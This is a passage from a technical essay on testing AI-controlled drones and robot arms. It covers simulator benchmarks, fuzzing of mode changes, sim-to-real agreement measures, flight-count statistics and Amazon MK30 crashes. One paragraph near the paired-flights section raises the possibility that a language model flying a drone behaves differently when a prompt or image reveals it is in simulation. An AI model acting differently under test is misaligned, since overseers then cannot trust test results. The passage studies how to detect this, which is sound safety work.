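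The results are dated, since the models are from 2023 and 2024, but they show that a collision-avoidance score means little without the score for completing the task, because a program that doesn't run can't cause a collision. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote working code 98.5% of the time but scored only 13.7% for avoiding collisions. CodeLlama-7B scored 99.1% for avoiding collisions but was worse at writing working code. Adding examples of safe responses to the prompt raised GPT-3.5-turbo's collision-avoidance score to 95.1%. The models still struggled with unintentionally dangerous instructions, such as one to take off, fly above a car and land.

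In a fully closed loop, the system's own actions can create or uncover hazards. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated household robots in 161 scenarios containing 388 safety risks. In one task, the robot has to put an apple on a plate. The plate is stained, but the robot can't see this until it opens the cupboard. A test that checked only the final scene would pass a robot that wiped the plate only after putting the apple on it. *IS-Bench* therefore attaches each safety condition to a risky step. About a quarter of the conditions must be met before the step, such as wiping the plate, and the rest after it, such as turning the stove off.

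The table shows how often two of the models completed a task, and how often they did so without breaking a safety condition.

| Safety instruction | GPT-4o: completed | GPT-4o: completed safely | Gemini 2.5 Pro: completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder to be careful | 81.3% | 33.8% | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| List the risks first, then plan | 53.8% | 33.8% | 75.0% | 52.5% |
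| Exact safety conditions supplied | 76.3% | 67.5% | 66.2% | 58.8% |

With only a general reminder, GPT-4o broke a safety condition in more than half of the tasks it completed. Listing the risks first made it complete fewer tasks overall and no more of them safely. Both models did much better when Lu and colleagues told them exactly what to watch for, which suggests that they mainly struggled to notice hazards. Newer models may do better.

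Models completed more tasks safely when they also received an accurate written description of the starting scene, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the text revealed the hazards. UAVBench's written scenarios may do the same. One of the safety measures counts only the conditions that a robot's actions trigger. One model met 100% of the triggered conditions that apply before a risky step, while completing only 1.8% of the tasks. A drone that never takes off also commits no violations, so a count of violations needs to be reported with the hours flown and missions completed.

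IS-Bench has no simulated people, so every change in the scene comes from the robot. DroneCATS includes targets that move on their own. At each step, the model receives an image from the drone's camera and picks one of four actions: fly towards a point in the image, turn, stop and think, or declare that it has arrived. A flight succeeds if the model declares arrival while the target is in view and within a set distance, usually 5 m outdoors. Park and colleagues tested ten models on 80 AirSim flights each and ran every flight twice.

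A model's score on a given type of task differed between the two rounds by 5 percentage points on average, and by as much as 20. Claude Opus 5, for example, found and followed a hidden moving target in 50% of flights in the first round and 30% in the second. With 20 flights per round, differences of this size can easily be due to chance. The results can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but not models with similar scores.

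The closed-loop test revealed a drawback of careful thinking that an offline test can't show. When a model selects the option to stop and think, the drone waits and a moving target gets further away. Park and colleagues removed the option and reran the flights. The success rate with moving targets rose for eight of the ten models, and from 29.1% to 37.8% overall, although part of the gain may come from other changes to the prompt.

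It also showed that reaching a target and recognising that one has reached it are different skills.

| Model | Flights that came close enough | Flights that succeeded | Declarations of arrival per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.5% | 64.4% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 55.0% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.1% | 21.2% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40.6% | 39.4% | 39.4 |

Qwen3.5-9B came close enough in 63% of flights but often flew on without declaring that it had arrived. The larger Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in nearly every flight that came close enough, but this may be because it declared arrival about 39 times per flight (last column). The scoring rule accepts any correct declaration and doesn't penalize false ones. If a drone drops a parcel or starts to land when it declares arrival, each false declaration could be a hazard. The rule also ignores collisions on the way. A team that wants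 to use DroneCATS for a safety claim would have to add false declarations and collisions to the oracle and count them separately from success.

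## Checking a simulator against the physical machine

A simulator can show failures that the physical drone would never have, which wastes engineers' time. It can also miss failures that the drone would have, which is more dangerous because engineers won't know to fix them.

A team can look for false failures by repeating the simulator's failed runs on the physical machine. Missed failures are harder to find, since any of the thousands of runs that passed in simulation might fail on the machine.

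### From 11,160 simulated flights to six real ones

The drone study *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* looked for false failures in this way. It introduced SaFUZZ, a fuzzer (a program that tests software by feeding it many varied inputs). The researchers tried it on Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system their group had been developing for about eight years.

The tests were meant to find faults in how control passes between the mission software, the PX4 autopilot and a human pilot. While the mission software flies the drone to a waypoint, PX4 is in "offboard" mode, in which it follows that software's commands. If the pilot flips a switch to take over, PX4 should change to "position" mode and the drone should stop and hover. If the drone continues its mission instead, the pilot has lost control of it.

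In each simulated flight, SaFUZZ sent a command at a random delay after the drone reached a chosen stage. One group of tests involved a geofence, a virtual boundary. When the drone crosses it, PX4 issues a warning, lands the drone or flies it home.

| What the tests covered | Runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot taking over at different stages of a flight | 3,600 | 10 |
| Commands to hover, land or return home, with disturbances such as wind and satellite errors | 6,480 | 56 |
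| Pilot commands around a geofence | 1,080 | 11 |

The 11,160 runs took 248 hours on one workstation, and 77 of them (0.7%) failed. Many of these failures had the same cause, so SaFUZZ grouped similar ones, picked examples from each group and ran more simulations around them. In one example, the pilot tried to take over during take-off. The command failed in all 20 runs with a delay of under a second, in 65% of runs with a delay of one to five seconds, and in none with a longer delay. This pattern revealed a cause the developers hadn't known about. Take-off begins in a different PX4 mode, and the pilot's command works only after the drone has switched to offboard mode.

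This process left 11 failure cases, which one of the researchers and the system's lead architect checked against the flight logs. Seven were faults in how Drone Response handled mode changes, one was a fault in PX4, and three were false alarms caused by the test oracle, not the simulator. On multi-rotor drones, PX4 treats its "loiter" mode as position mode because the two behave alike, but the oracle's rules counted this as an unexpected mode. A team therefore needs to check its oracle before attributing a false failure to the simulator.

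The researchers then tested six of the eight genuine cases on a physical six-rotor drone, using the same software versions as in the simulation. They left out a case in which satellite errors made the drone switch back and forth between landing and taking off, because they couldn't easily control satellite conditions outdoors. They also left out the PX4 fault, in which the motors stayed armed after landing, because landing in the mode involved could cause a crash.

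| Failure in simulation | Result on the physical drone |
|---|---|
| Ignored a command to land while hovering | Reproduced: it began to land, then flew on to the next waypoint |
| Ignored the pilot taking over during take-off | Reproduced |
| Ignored a command to return home during take-off | Reproduced |
| Switched rapidly between landing and offboard mode after crossing a geofence | Reproduced: it nearly crashed before the pilot stepped in |
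| Ignored the pilot while returning home after crossing a geofence | Not reproduced |
| Ignored the pilot after a geofence warning | Not reproduced: it responded at once |

All three cases without a geofence occurred on the physical drone, but only one of the three with a geofence did. The researchers conclude that the simulator probably models geofences poorly. They also noticed that the physical drone's geofence behaved inconsistently and often triggered earlier than expected. The simulated geofence may therefore have produced failures that the drone didn't have, without reproducing the early triggering that it did have. This matters for the search drone near the airport if it relies on a geofence to enforce its 150 m ceiling.

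Timing could also explain the two cases that didn't recur. SaFUZZ controls its delays in milliseconds. In the field, one person watched a screen and told the pilot when the drone had reached the right stage, and the pilot flipped a switch. If a fault appears only when the command arrives within a certain second, a hand-timed flight could easily miss it. Repeated flights with automatic timing would be needed to show that the drone doesn't have these two faults.

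Six cases is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for four out of six runs from 22% to 96%, even if we treat them as a random selection, which they weren't. The more useful result is that all the disagreements involved the geofence, so the team knows which part of the simulator to distrust.

#### What ordinary testing had missed

To find out whether normal testing would have caught the same faults, the researchers ran SaFUZZ on a copy of the code frozen in January 2024 and compared the results with the faults that the developers had found by July 2025. In those 18 months, the developers ran thousands of hours of simulation and made hundreds of real flights, but found only one of the eight faults, the ignored command to land. They also found a fault that SaFUZZ couldn't have detected, because it was in a feature added after January 2024.

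The researchers searched code changes for the names of modes and states to find the developers' fixes, and relied on the architect's knowledge for the rest. The developers may have found other faults without recording them. Even so, the comparison suggests that a fault the simulator can reproduce can still go unnoticed if nobody sends the right command at the right moment.

### A fault that appeared only in real take-offs

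Some faults never appear in the simulator, however long a team searches. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same research group, describes a take-off fault that troubled the team's drones for several months. It occurred in about one in seven real take-offs and never in the simulator. That figure is rough, because the paper mentions the fault only in passing and gives no flight counts.

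Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for its absence from the simulator. If each simulated take-off had had a one in seven chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 20 take-offs would have been

1 − (6/7)²⁰ = 0.95,

and in 50 take-offs it would have been over 99.9%. The simulator must have lacked whatever was causing the fault, so running it for longer wouldn't have helped.

Chambers and colleagues say that race conditions in particular may occur only in the real world. In a race condition, two programs run at the same time and the result depends on which one finishes first. The programs may always finish in the same order on a desktop computer but sometimes in the reverse order on the drone's slower computer. Chambers and colleagues don't say whether a race condition caused the take-off fault.

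Tests with simulated pilots also miss failures. *HIFuzz* tests a drone at three levels. The team first ran 700 simulated flights with a program standing in for the pilot, then repeated 29 of them in the simulator with a person holding a real radio transmitter. The third level is a field test, and the team had run only one when it published its results.

Each level of testing gave different information about a throttle mistake. Pilots had to move the throttle to neutral during take-off so that the drone would hover if they took over. In the field they almost always remembered, but they often left it slightly off neutral because they were busy supervising several drones. Testers can program the same mistake, but that doesn't show how often a busy person makes it. The team fixed the problem by changing the software so that the drone could take off with the throttle already in neutral.

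#### Replaying known incidents

Testers can look for missing parts in a simulator by starting with past accidents and near misses. Chambers and colleagues based their tests on two incidents from their own records. In one, a drone crossed a geofence, but the pilot hadn't set any action for it. The throttle was slightly above neutral, and the drone flew off course and climbed to 734 feet (224 m), over the legal limit of 400 feet (122 m). In a later simulator test, switching modes at the wrong moment made the drone climb to 377 m. This suggests that the simulator can reproduce this kind of runaway climb, although the test didn't copy the original flight.

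Their records also include a flight in which the autopilot had the wrong altitude reading and flew the drone home alarmingly close to the ground. A simulator that always supplies the correct altitude can't reproduce that incident. This would be a serious gap for the search drone, whose safety claim concerns altitude. A team can look for other gaps by trying to recreate each incident in its own log. Any incident it can't recreate points to something the simulator lacks.

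### Matching the machine's movements

Before comparing failures, a team should check whether the simulated machine moves like the real one. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company did this for a two-armed robot. It recorded the real arms' movements, sent the same commands to the simulated arms and measured the differences. A search program then adjusted two settings, which control how strongly each simulated joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it resists moving. For each recording, the program tried to minimise

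E(p) + 5 × E(R) + 0.1 × L(p) + 0.5 × L(R).

E(p) is the root mean square position error in millimetres, and E(R) is the root mean square rotation error in degrees. L(p) and L(R) are the 95th percentiles of the same errors. They penalise occasional large errors, which have little effect on E(p) and E(R). These two terms would matter even more for a drone, because one brief error of 3 m can cause a collision even if the typical error is 10 cm.

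X Square Robot chose the simulator's settings using some recordings and tested them on others, to avoid settings that suit only the movements used for tuning. It reports that the simulated arms then followed the real ones to within millimetres. But it warns that the settings that best reproduce a movement may not be best for tasks in which the robot touches things, because those tasks also depend on the objects and on forces that the recordings don't include. A drone simulator tuned on calm flights could likewise be inaccurate for gusts and landings.

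The objects in a simulated scene need checking too. For *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built more than 230,000 indoor scenes for testing robots. They let each scene settle for about 20 seconds and removed objects that kept jittering. They also tested whether loose objects could be lifted and whether doors and drawers could open. They compared the objects' weights with estimates from a language model, which can catch large errors but is no substitute for weighing the real objects. The simulated robot arm was based on better evidence, because the researchers tuned it on recordings of a real arm picking up and pushing cubes of known weight.

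### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a team tests N policies both in simulation and on the physical machine. Policy i succeeds at a rate s(i) in simulation and p(i) on the machine. Researchers often summarise how well the two sets of results agree with the Pearson correlation,

Σ(s(i) − s̄)(p(i) − p̄) / √(Σ(s(i) − s̄)² × Σ(p(i) − p̄)²),

where s̄ and p̄ are the averages. It is 1 if the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and around 0 if there is no linear relationship. The rank correlation used earlier for driving benchmarks ignores the size of the differences and considers only the order.

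A third measure, the mean maximum rank violation, shows how much a wrong order could cost. For each policy, look for the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest gap in physical success among them (or zero if there are none). Then average these gaps over all the policies:

(1/N) × Σ max |p(i) − p(j)| × V(i,j).

The maximum is over all policies j. V(i,j) is 1 if policies i and j rank in opposite orders in simulation and in reality, and 0 otherwise. A result of zero means the simulator ranked every pair correctly.

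A small example comes from the four models that Park and colleagues flew in Isaac Sim, in AirSim and on a physical drone. On the physical drone, the fine-tuned Cosmos model scored 55%, Gemini 45%, Claude 30% and Qwen 10%. Isaac Sim ranked Gemini, Claude and Qwen in the right order but put Cosmos last. Each model's maximum rank violation is the largest gap between its physical score and that of a model it was misranked against: 10 points for Gemini, 25 for Claude, 45 for Qwen and 45 for Cosmos. The mean is 125/4, or about 31 points.

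| Agreement with the physical drone | Isaac Sim | AirSim |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −0.26 | 0.46 |
| Rank correlation | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 31 points | 15 points |
| Average gap in success rate, ignoring direction | 36 points | 17.5 points |

AirSim agreed better on every measure. But with only four models, one change in their order can greatly alter the correlations, and the differences in scenes may explain some of the disagreement.

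Each of the four models had a success rate in AirSim that differed from its rate in physical flights by between 11 and 24 percentage points. Three did better in AirSim and one did worse, so the differences partly cancelled out in the averages, which were 40.5% in AirSim and 35% in physical flights.

### Better agreement for robot arms

Studies of robot arms have found much stronger correlations. Kim and colleagues tested existing robot policies in their simulated scenes and compared the results with physical trials from other projects. For picking up objects, the Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the rank correlation was 0.98. The physical scores came from 752 picking trials by the RoboArena evaluation project. The correlations for opening and closing drawers and similar objects were also positive, but they were less certain and based on fewer physical trials.

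The scores agreed well even though the simulated and physical robots were in different rooms and handled different objects, which suggests that the simulator is useful for ranking policies at picking things up. But the comparison can't show whether the simulator gets the success rate right, because a score of 60% in one doesn't mean the same as 60% in the other. In simulation, the robot succeeds if it lifts the right object by at least 1 cm, whereas the RoboArena scores include partial credit. The correlation is also less precise than one might expect from the large number of trials, because its precision depends mainly on how many policies the researchers compared.

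Kim and colleagues mention AutoEval, a system that reduces the human work in physical trials of certain tasks. It uses one program to check whether the robot succeeded and another to reset the scene. This would suit a drone that practises the same approach all day, but it would help less with crashes because the program can't repair a broken drone.

X Square Robot matched simulation more closely to reality by copying a physical test booth, including its lighting and objects. It compared the simulated and physical booths on eight tasks, using a single policy fine-tuned only on real-robot demonstrations.

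| Tasks | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of progress scores |
|---|---|---|
| Five general tasks | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| All eight, including three precision tasks | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The company's main reported correlation, 0.84, counts partial progress through each task. The correlation for full success is lower, and with only eight tasks it is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.95 by the rough method used earlier for driving planners. Because the company tested only one policy, the correlations show whether the same tasks are difficult in the simulator and on the physical machine, but not whether the simulator can be used to choose the better of two policies.

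The results on individual tasks are more revealing than the correlations. The robot succeeded in putting a pair of glasses on a shelf 70% of the time in reality but never in simulation, so a team that trusted the simulator would have rejected a policy that usually worked. If the simulated robot misplaced the glasses, their legs could fold up, and the policy couldn't recover because it hadn't seen that situation in training.

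The success rates for putting a spoon in a bowl were similar, at 100% in reality and 80% in simulation. But in the company's example, the real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, while the simulated one needed about ten. Nearly every simulated run showed the same pattern. Success rates don't measure this difference, which could be important for safety. A drone that reaches its target after nine near misses is much less safe than one that flies straight there. Testers should therefore also compare the closest distance to obstacles, the number of attempts and the time taken.

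### Simulators that learn from recordings

A simulator can use a learned world model instead of physics equations written by engineers. This model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after its next action. The policy receives the predicted images and chooses another action, and the network predicts again, so the test is closed-loop.

This makes unusual scenes easier to set up. A tester might edit a child or a power line into the first image and see what the policy does, without building a 3D model of either. This could be a quick way to look for bad decisions, such as a robot arm reaching for a knife when a child's hand is next to it.

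Such a model is harder to trust for counting collisions. Recordings of normal operation contain few crashes, so the network may have little basis for predicting one. A drone that should hit a mast might pass through it, or the mast might vanish. Small errors can also build up, because the network bases each prediction on its earlier ones. In an ordinary simulator, the test oracle can read the exact distance between a drone and a mast, but in generated video it has to estimate that distance from the images. An estimate that is wrong by a metre is of little use for checking a limit of 1.5 m. A learned world model therefore needs the same comparison with physical trials as any other simulator, including trials in which something goes wrong.

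### Why high correlation is not enough for safety

Like rank correlation, Pearson correlation can be perfect even when every failure rate is wrong. Suppose three versions of the search drone's software leave the altitude band 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 times per 1,000 hours in simulation, but 1, 2 and 4 times in real flight. Both correlations are 1, and the mean maximum rank violation is zero. The safety claim allows less than one excursion per 1,000 hours, so all three versions would meet it in simulation but fail it in real flight.

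Physical trials also tend to be too few to include rare events. If a drone leaves its altitude band in one flight out of 1,000, 20 flights have a 2% chance of including an excursion. Correlations based on such trials measure how well the simulator predicts common results, such as whether the drone usually finds its target. The simulator could be completely wrong about excursions without lowering the correlation.

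A simulator may also be accurate only in the conditions that someone has checked. X Square Robot compared simulation and reality in its copy of the test booth, but its full benchmark also varies the backgrounds, lighting and objects. With these changes, its best policy's success rate in simulation fell from 53.9% to 34.3% overall, and from 90% to zero for putting a cup on a plate. The physical comparison didn't include such changes, so it doesn't show whether a real robot would do as badly.

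Kim and colleagues also used their simulator to test how sensitive robot policies are to changes in conditions. Blocking the camera on the robot's wrist cut one policy's success rate to 2%, but changing the brightness of the lighting had little effect. An older policy, π0, normally scored 14 points below its successor, π0.5, but came within one point of it when the instructions used phrases common in the training data. These results are good reasons to try the same changes on a physical robot. The correlation of 0.96 doesn't confirm them, because it comes from the benchmark's standard conditions.

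### A validation plan for the search drone

To use a simulator as evidence for the search drone's altitude claim, a team needs to know how large the errors in its simulated heights can be. It should set an acceptable error before making any comparison flights, because afterwards it may be tempted to accept whatever error it finds. If the team chooses 5 m, for example, a simulated flight agrees with a real one when its highest and lowest points are both within 5 m of the real ones.

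The tolerance also changes the pass mark in simulation. The real drone must stay between 30 m and 150 m, so the team should require the simulated drone to stay between 35 m and 145 m. If a simulated flight passes this test, the real flight can leave the 30 m to 150 m range only if the simulator is wrong by more than 5 m.

The team also needs a precise oracle, or rule for deciding whether a flight passes. Four reviewers of the *HIFuzz* tests judged whether each of 29 flights was acceptable, and at first they disagreed on 12. With disagreements like these, a team couldn't tell whether the simulator or the reviewers had changed the result.

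#### Making the paired flights

For each real flight, the team records the starting point, the wind, the battery level and the exact time of every command. It also measures the drone's true height, as the safety claim requires. It then recreates the flight in the simulator with the same software and the recorded conditions, and runs it several times in case the results vary. The team must not adjust the simulator to fit these flights. If it needs to tune the wind model or the drone's response, it should use a separate set of flights.

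The choice of flights matters as much as their number. The SaFUZZ researchers repeated only cases that had failed in simulation, which is a good way to find false failures but not missed ones. To find missed failures, the team should also fly a random selection of missions that passed. It can then sort the results like this:

| | Real flight fails | Real flight passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation fails** | The simulator found a real fault | False failure |
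| **Simulation passes** | Missed failure | Both agree that the flight was safe |

The take-off fault in *HIFuzz* belongs in the bottom left. Any set of 20 real flights would probably have revealed it, because every flight includes a take-off. If a simulated failure is too dangerous to repeat on the physical machine, the team should list it as unchecked, not as a false failure.

If a language model makes the mission decisions, it should receive the same instructions in the simulator as in real flight. A prompt that mentions a simulation, or a camera image that looks artificial, could make the model behave differently than it would in real flight. The team can compare how often the model returns home early or asks its operator for help in matching simulated and real situations. A large difference would be a reason not to trust the simulated decisions, even if the drone's simulated movements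 closely match its real ones.

#### How many pairs, and what they allow

If the team picks its missions at random from the conditions of interest, 59 pairs that all agree are enough to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of flights would agree to within 5 m. If only 95% agreed, the chance of 59 agreements in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A plan that allows one disagreement needs 93 pairs. The team has to choose between the two plans in advance, and can't start with 59 pairs and add more after one disagrees.

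The result is still consistent with larger errors in up to 5% of flights, which is far more than the rate of excursions the claim allows. Paired flights can therefore support a simulated failure rate but can't prove it on their own. Combining the paired-flight and simulation results into one estimate is a separate statistical problem.

Finally, the team should write down where its result applies. With invented figures, the statement might read:

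> In at least 95% of search flights, the simulator predicts the drone's highest and lowest points to within 5 m (95% confidence). This applies to the current aircraft, autopilot version and decision model, in crosswinds of up to 8 m/s and with working satellite positioning. We have not validated the simulator for geofence actions, take-off, landing or encounters with other aircraft.

The safety claim covers crosswinds of up to 12 m/s, but this statement doesn't justify relying on simulated flights in winds between 8 and 12 m/s. The team can make more paired flights in strong winds or narrow the claim to crosswinds of up to 8 m/s.

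The statement also no longer holds once the software changes, including the simulator's own settings. In its default mode, X Square Robot's simulator calculates movement and draws camera images at the same time. This cuts the average time per step from about 47 to 22 milliseconds on the company's test computer, but each image reaches the policy one step late. Turning on an option like this after validating a simulator changes what the policy sees, so the team needs to repeat at least some of the paired flights.

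## Designing field tests and reading their results

Field tests expose a real drone to real wind, dust and radio interference, and a mistake can destroy it or injure someone. Teams therefore start where a failure would do the least damage and widen the conditions as the evidence builds up. A record without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because rare failures take thousands of flights to find and a safety pilot prevents some of them.

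### Four stages

The robot-arm project *RoboArena* admits new policies in steps. Its organisers first check that a policy accepts and returns data in the right format. A trained evaluator then runs it on a few tasks, ready to step in if needed. Only policies that pass go to the other laboratories. Testing a drone requires more steps, since it can fall on people or fly away.

The plan below is an example for the search drone near the airport. A real operator would have to agree on the limits with the aviation authority.

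| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| **Bench and tethered tests** | The exact software has passed its simulated tests, and the model answers within its time limit on the onboard computer | A motor starts or stops without a command, a false sensor reading causes a dangerous action, or the cut-off switch fails |
| **Closed site with a safety pilot** | Pilot takeover and flight termination have worked every time on the bench, and nobody uninvolved is under the flight area | The radio link drops, the drone leaves its test band, or the pilot takes over for a reason nobody can explain |
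| **Wider conditions** | The drone has made at least 20 take-offs and landings without an unexplained fault | Any of the above happens, or the wind or position error exceeds that day's limit |
| **Limited operation** | One software version has completed all the flights that the claim requires, and the authority has given permission | The drone violates the claim, conditions leave the approved range, or anyone changes the software |

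A fixed-wing drone can't hover on a tether, so its first stage of testing takes place on a stand. The team clamps the aircraft down, runs the motors, feeds each sensor false readings and watches how the software reacts. The team can also test a multi-rotor drone while it hovers on a short tether that stops it from flying away.

Flight termination deserves its own test because a team may need it on any flight. *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a UK accident report, describes a fixed-wing drone that lost command and control during a verification flight over Salisbury Plain, a military training area, in December 2025. The flight ended in a deliberate termination and the aircraft was beyond repair, but the same failure over a town could have killed someone.

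### How many flights a claim needs

As with repeated simulation runs, the chance that n independent flights all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one fails. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a team needs enough clean flights to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 flights. A quick approximation for small p is 3/p.

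The formula also works backwards. After n flights without a failure, a team can rule out failure rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 45% after five flights, 11% after 25, and 3% after 100.

*LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning* (Miera, Szolc and Kryjak, 2023) reports 25 flights in a real forest by a drone trained to fly between trees. The drone had scored 91% over 100 flights in a simple simulator and then avoided every tree in five flights in Gazebo. In the forest, it avoided every tree in only 13 flights (52%). In another seven, it hit a tree but flew on, and the paper counts those as successes too, which gives 80%. The fair comparison with the simple simulator's 91% is 52%, because a simulated flight had to be free of collisions to count as a success. With 25 flights, the 95% confidence interval for the 52% runs from about 31% to 72%.

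#### Hours and phases of flight

To show with 95% confidence that the search drone leaves its altitude band less than once per 1,000 flight hours, testers would need to fly it for 2,996 hours without an excursion, or 5,992 half-hour flights. The formula is −ln(0.05)/r, where r is the claimed maximum rate per hour. Showing that a drone meets EASA's target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours would take almost 3 million hours without a death, or about 342 years of continuous flying by one drone.

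A fault tied to one phase of flight needs a separate count of how many times that phase was tested. A two-hour flight adds two hours to the altitude evidence but only one take-off. The take-off fault described earlier occurred about once in seven take-offs, so the chance of not seeing it in five take-offs is (6/7)⁵, or 46%. It takes 20 take-offs to bring that chance below 5%, which is where the figure in the stage table comes from.

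#### What one failure does

A single failure ends a zero-failure plan. If one of the 2,995 flights fails, the team can rule out only rates above about 1.6 per 1,000. A plan that allows for failures needs more flights, but a good drone is more likely to pass it:

| Failures allowed | Flights needed | Chance that a drone with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% |
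| 2 | 6,294 | 97% |

With the first plan, a drone ten times better than the claim requires would still fail the test about a quarter of the time.

As with the paired flights, the team has to choose its plan in advance. Suppose it starts with the zero-failure plan, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,742 flights. A drone whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise that chance again.

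#### Flights that fail together

The formula assumes that flights are independent, but flights on the same day share weather, software and ground crew. *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025), an environmental review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers a busy test programme for Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, with up to 48 daylight flights a day on up to five days a week at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. They include training flights and "durability and reliability" flights. At the maximum pace, 2,995 flights would take 63 flying days, or about three months.

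If a fault depends entirely on the day's weather, those three months contain 63 independent tests, not 2,995. Sixty-three days without a failure rule out only faults that would appear on more than about 4.6% of days. Spreading the flights over several seasons is therefore better than fitting them into one dry spell.

#### The same sum for cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death before anyone could say with 95% confidence that their death rate was lower. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

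Waymo's taxis have since made part of the comparison possible. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company analysed 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, and found fewer injury crashes than human drivers had in the same areas. Deaths are too rare for a similar result. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even zero deaths would have ruled out only rates above 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate.

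Robot arms can collect trials much faster. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoEval* that one earlier evaluation took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human work. Their automated test stations run about 500 trials a day and need human help about three times a day, so 2,995 trials would take about six days. But when failures are rare, mistakes by the program that judges success matter. If it wrongly marked 1% of successful trials as failures, 2,995 flawless trials would produce about 30 false alarms.

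### Two drones that thought they had landed

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house on the Pendleton range and flew back to its landing pad. While it was still 217 feet (66 m) up, its software cut power to all six propellers, and it fell to the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same from 183 feet (56 m). Nobody was hurt.

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) explains the cause using documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents. The drones measure their height with lidar, which bounces laser light off the ground. Because of false lidar readings, the software registered that the drones had landed and switched off the motors. A recent software update had made such readings more likely. The NTSB's official probable cause for one crash, reproduced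 in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is also an improper altitude indication from a recent update.

Sources disagree about the weather. Claims Journal describes light rain and attributes the false readings to it. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. If rain set off the fault, a team could look for it by flying in rain, but otherwise the fault can occur in dry weather too.

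The older MK27 also had two metal switches underneath that closed on touching the ground. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the drone registered a landing only when two of its three landing sensors indicated one. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. It disputes that they would have prevented the crashes and says it has found other ways to do their job. Either way, thousands of safe landings by the MK27 would have been poor evidence that the MK30 would land safely, because the two drones detected landings differently.

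The MK30 had started commercial deliveries with FAA approval a month earlier, so previous testing had not prevented this failure. FLYING describes the December flights as tests of the new software, so using the range did limit the damage. A cheaper test might have found the fault first. A tester can clamp the drone to a stand, feed the lidar input a reading of zero while the other instruments indicate a height of 60 m, and check that the motors keep running.

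During the four-minute gap, a stop rule that grounded only the aircraft that failed would have left the second drone flying with the same software. The rule has to cover every aircraft with that software version, and the team needs a safe procedure for those already in the air. Ordering them all to land would have been wrong in December, because the fault appeared during descent.

### Why a good record can mislead

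#### The pilot steps in

A safety pilot takes over before a mistake becomes an accident, so the test doesn't show what the drone would have done by itself. Suppose the search drone is climbing at 2 m/s towards its 150 m ceiling. If the pilot needs three seconds to react and the drone climbs another 2 m while levelling off, the pilot has to start reacting by 142 m. The test then can't show whether the drone would have levelled off at 145 m without the pilot.

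One solution is to give the drone a narrower altitude band than the real one. The team could tell it to stay between 60 m and 120 m and have the pilot step in only at 40 m or 140 m. If the drone climbs through 120 m, the team can record a real violation that endangers nobody. But the wind may be weaker at 120 m than at 150 m, so some flights still have to go higher.

#### The team picks the place and the weather

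Miera and colleagues chose a part of the forest as similar as possible to their simulator, with few low branches or shrubs. That was sensible for a first trial, but the 52% result might well have been lower in denser woodland.

The Pendleton range is similarly easy. The FAA describes the area as having few or no trees and no bodies of water, so tests there can't show how a drone copes with features the range lacks. FLYING reports that Amazon discovered a problem with dust and altitude sensors only after flying in the Arizona desert. In November 2025, an MK30 leaving a customer's garden in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable.

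A site can also change after the team has checked it. In October 2025, two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent copy of the official record, ground crews scanned the area for obstacles at about 6:58 and found none. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone struck it at 9:49. The next scan was due around midday. The record doesn't assign a cause, but the times show how a crew can follow its normal procedure and still miss a new obstacle. A field test wouldn't reveal this problem if no new obstacles appeared at the site between scans.

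Weather has a similar effect. Suppose 3% of real missions take place in crosswinds between 8 and 12 m/s. A random sample of 2,995 flights would include about 90 of them. Even if all 90 were completed without a failure, the failure rate in those winds could still be over 3%. If the team doesn't fly on windy days, it has no evidence about how the drone performs in those conditions.

#### The software changes

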